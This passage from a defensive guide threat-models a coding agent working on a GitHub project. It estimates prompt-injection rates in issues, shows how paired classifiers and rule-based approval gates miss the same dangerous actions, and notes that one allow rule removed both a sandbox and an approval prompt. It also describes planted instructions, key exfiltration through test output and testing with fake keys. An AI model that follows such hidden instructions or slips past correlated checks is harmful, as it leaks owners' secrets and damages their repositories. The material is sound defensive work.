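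| The agent overwrites shared history | 1 in 500 | 1 | 4 days | 4 days |

The leak has the highest expected loss, the stolen key is the most severe threat, and the overwritten history is the most frequent. Following Microsoft's advice to set priorities by impact would put the key first.

We can check the table's invented figure of 0.05 successful leaks a year against real data. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack per 3.3 million items. If Maya's agent reads 20 items in each session, or 10,000 a year, it should encounter about 0.003 hidden attacks a year. The table's figure is more than 16 times as high. At the measured rate, even if every attack succeeded, the expected loss from leaks would be only 0.6 days a year, well below the loss from overwritten history.

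The measured rate could still be too low for Maya. It leaves out attacks in visible text, and attackers concentrate on prominent projects, so a popular library would face more attacks than an obscure one. Because the rate is uncertain, it makes sense to try several inputs before relying on the ranking. In this case, at least one threat is worth controlling under any plausible inputs, and the accident needs attention even if no attacker ever notices Tidebook.

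### Repeated exposure

A small chance of failure can become a large one when the agent meets many hostile texts. Suppose each text has a 0.1 per cent chance of misleading the agent, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

With 100 texts the chance is about 10 per cent, and with 3,000 it is about 95 per cent.

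The calculation counts only hostile texts. At the average rate for hidden attacks, an agent would have to read about 3.3 billion items to encounter 1,000 such attacks. The 63 per cent figure therefore has little bearing on Maya's ordinary year. It is more relevant to a company with many agents, or to a project that an attacker targets repeatedly. In the GitHub data, one account posted 11 bait issues in a day.

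Repeated attempts are also rarely independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports the same pattern in tests of a 2024 model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The average success rate of five kinds of attack rose only from 57 to 80 per cent after 25 attempts at each. Sending the same text 1,000 times would therefore probably succeed less often than the formula predicts, while 1,000 different attacks would come closer to the prediction.

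### Controls that fail together

Two controls that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions would together miss 1 per cent, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This is true only if their failures are independent. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If B misses half of the actions that A misses, the pair misses 5 per cent. If B misses all of them, the pair misses 10 per cent, the same as A alone.

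*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 actions that an approval gate should block. The gates were language model judges and a set of rules that matched patterns in the action's text.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

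When one of the two models missed an action, the other missed it too about half the time. The rules were less accurate than either model but made different mistakes, so they were a better second check. Yang could not tell how much of the overlap in the models' misses came from similar reasoning and how much from some actions being hard for any gate to judge.

The rules' good result may not hold against an attacker who studies them, which the experiment did not test. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 per cent of dangerous actions in a set from areas they were not written for. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, also found that estimates based on separate measurements overstated how well the combined defences worked.

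Anthropic writes that auto mode's two layers, a scan for planted instructions and the classifier, "compound". The classifier never sees the text that may have fooled the scan, which is a good reason to expect fewer attacks to get past both. But the error rates in Anthropic's post are for the classifier alone, so they don't measure how often both layers miss the same attack.

Controls can also fail together for reasons other than a shared error in judgment. In the version of Codex that Li tested, one allow rule removed both the approval prompt and the sandbox. For Maya, combining a classifier with a limit that GitHub enforces is better than using two classifiers, provided that no single setting turns off both the classifier and the limit.

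### Applying the controls one at a time

Maya's first control is a fine-grained token limited to Tidebook. She also puts gh's stored login, saved Git passwords and SSH keys out of the agent's reach.

The agent can no longer open any of the 40 private repositories through GitHub, but it can still read the six copies on the laptop. A hostile issue is as likely to mislead the agent as before, so only the size of the loss changes. If all the repositories are equally valuable, the loss falls from 200 days to 30, and the expected loss from 10 days a year to 1.5.

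Maya can use these tokens because she owns Tidebook. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, they don't yet work for people who are only collaborators on a repository, or for non-members contributing to a public project. Such a developer could give the agent a token for their own copy of the project and open the pull request by hand.

The second control is to run the tests without network access, which is the default in OpenAI Codex's workspace-write mode. A script can still read the publishing key but can't send it directly. It could print the key in the test output, which enters the agent's context, or write it to a file that the agent later commits. Installing packages also requires the network, and their scripts may run during installation. If these routes leave a tenth of the original risk, the expected loss falls from 7.5 days to 0.75.

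The third control is to protect `main` and `next`. GitHub's branch protection is free for public repositories, and by default it blocks force pushes and deletion but exempts administrators. Maya is an administrator and the agent acts under her account, so she also has to select "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". The token should have no permission to administer the repository, or the agent might be able to remove the rule. Some accidents could still affect unprotected branches. If those are a tenth of the total, the expected loss falls from 4 days to 0.4.

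| Controls in place | What the agent can still reach | Leak | Stolen key | Overwritten history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 private repositories; any host; shared branches in all 41 repositories | 10 | 7.5 | 4 | 21.5 days |
| Token for one repository | Six private copies on the laptop; any host; Tidebook's shared branches | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 13 days |
| Also no network during tests | As above, but tests can contact no host | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 6.25 days |
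| Also protected branches | As above, but only unprotected branches in Tidebook | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 2.65 days |

The figures in days are only as reliable as their inputs, but Maya can check the number of repositories, hosts and branches. Most of the remaining loss in the table comes from the six private copies, because the agent's own commands still have network access. Running the agent where it can't open those folders or the key file would reduce both of the larger remaining risks.

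With these controls, Maya can replace the assumption "The agent reads no private repository" in the register with "The token gives no access to private repositories", which a hostile issue can't make false. She can also replace the assumptions about the tests' network use and, at least for protected branches, about rewriting commits.

None of the three controls protects Tidebook's users from a vulnerability that a misled agent adds to the code. Maya or a colleague has to review the fix before releasing it, and the threat model should list a missed vulnerability as a remaining risk.

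### Testing the assumptions safely

Maya should run the tests in a private copy of Tidebook with invented data, using a separate account on the laptop. If her GitHub plan doesn't include protected branches for private repositories, she can test the branch protection rule in a disposable public one. She should not try hostile text on somebody else's project. Nakibly and Babo counted such probes as attacks even when they appeared to be security research, because a successful probe can collect real secrets.

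Maya could test whether the agent follows text in an issue by hiding a harmless request there, such as adding a particular word to the pull request's title. Some real projects already do something similar to identify automated contributions, including one that asks agents to add three robot emojis to the title. If the word appears, hidden text can influence the agent. This doesn't prove that the agent would obey a harmful instruction, since a model may add an emoji when asked but refuse to reveal a password. If the word doesn't appear, Maya should check the transcript to see whether the hidden text reached the model.

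To test for theft, she can replace the real key with a unique fake one that opens nothing. After each run, she searches the transcript, the commits and a log of network requests for the fake key. A simple search would miss an encoded copy, so the log should also record any unexpected connection.

Each action that should fail needs a similar one that should work. Otherwise, a broken internet connection could look like a successful network block.

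| Limit | Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Token for one repository | Reading the test copy of Tidebook | Reading a second private test repository |
| No network during tests | A test that reads a project file | A test that contacts a server Maya runs |
| Protected branches | An ordinary push to `next` | A force push to `next` |
| No access to credentials | A test that opens a dummy file inside the project | A test that opens the made-up key |

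The second repository has to be private because GitHub lets every fine-grained token read all public repositories. The test of the last limit will fail until Maya makes the key file unreadable. Li used paired controls when testing complete products, and all 56 controls gave the expected result. This showed that the products' checks were active when the attacks got past them.

A limit that GitHub or the operating system enforces should give the same result every time, so a few attempts after each change are usually enough to test it. A model's behaviour varies, so testing it takes many runs and a record of how many there were. "0 of 30 runs followed the marker, using 30 different wordings", with the model, harness version and date, is much more useful than "The agent ignored the marker".

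As with the 720 runs in Anthropic's test, repeating one text gives less evidence than trying a new one. If Maya tries 30 different wordings and none works, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 10 per cent. If she instead tries three wordings ten times each and none works, the upper bound is 63 per cent.

### When to revise the threat model

| Event | Example | What Maya should check again |
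|---|---|---|
| A new tool or service | She connects the agent to an error tracker | Who can write the text it returns, and which credential it uses |
| A changed permission default | Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026 | Which commands run without a prompt |
| A model upgrade | The provider replaces the model behind the agent or the classifier | Marker tests, with new wordings, and the miss rates in the register |
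| A security advisory | gh, Git or the harness has a newly discovered flaw | The installed version and every assumption that the flaw affects |
| A change to the project | A private repository gains a copy on the laptop, or a new shared branch appears | What the agent can read and overwrite |
| An incident or a failed test | The made-up key appears in a commit | The whole route from the key to the commit |

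Testing after a model upgrade should include new attacks as well as old ones. When CAISI tested an upgraded model in its 2024 experiments, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the strongest new one 81 per cent. A strengthened safeguard can also miss attacks it used to catch. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

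Some changes happen without notice. For one of the models in Yang's experiment, 50 of 112 batches ran on an older version than the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field recording which model had answered. Maya should therefore log the model that actually responds, if the harness shows it.

Advisories are too frequent for her to redo everything after each one. Li counted 171 over 16 months, or almost 11 a month, though most concern one product that she may not use. She can search the register for the affected program and recheck only the assumptions that involve it. Some vendors fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so she also needs a regular date for a full review. The token's expiry date is convenient because the agent loses GitHub access then until she renews the token.
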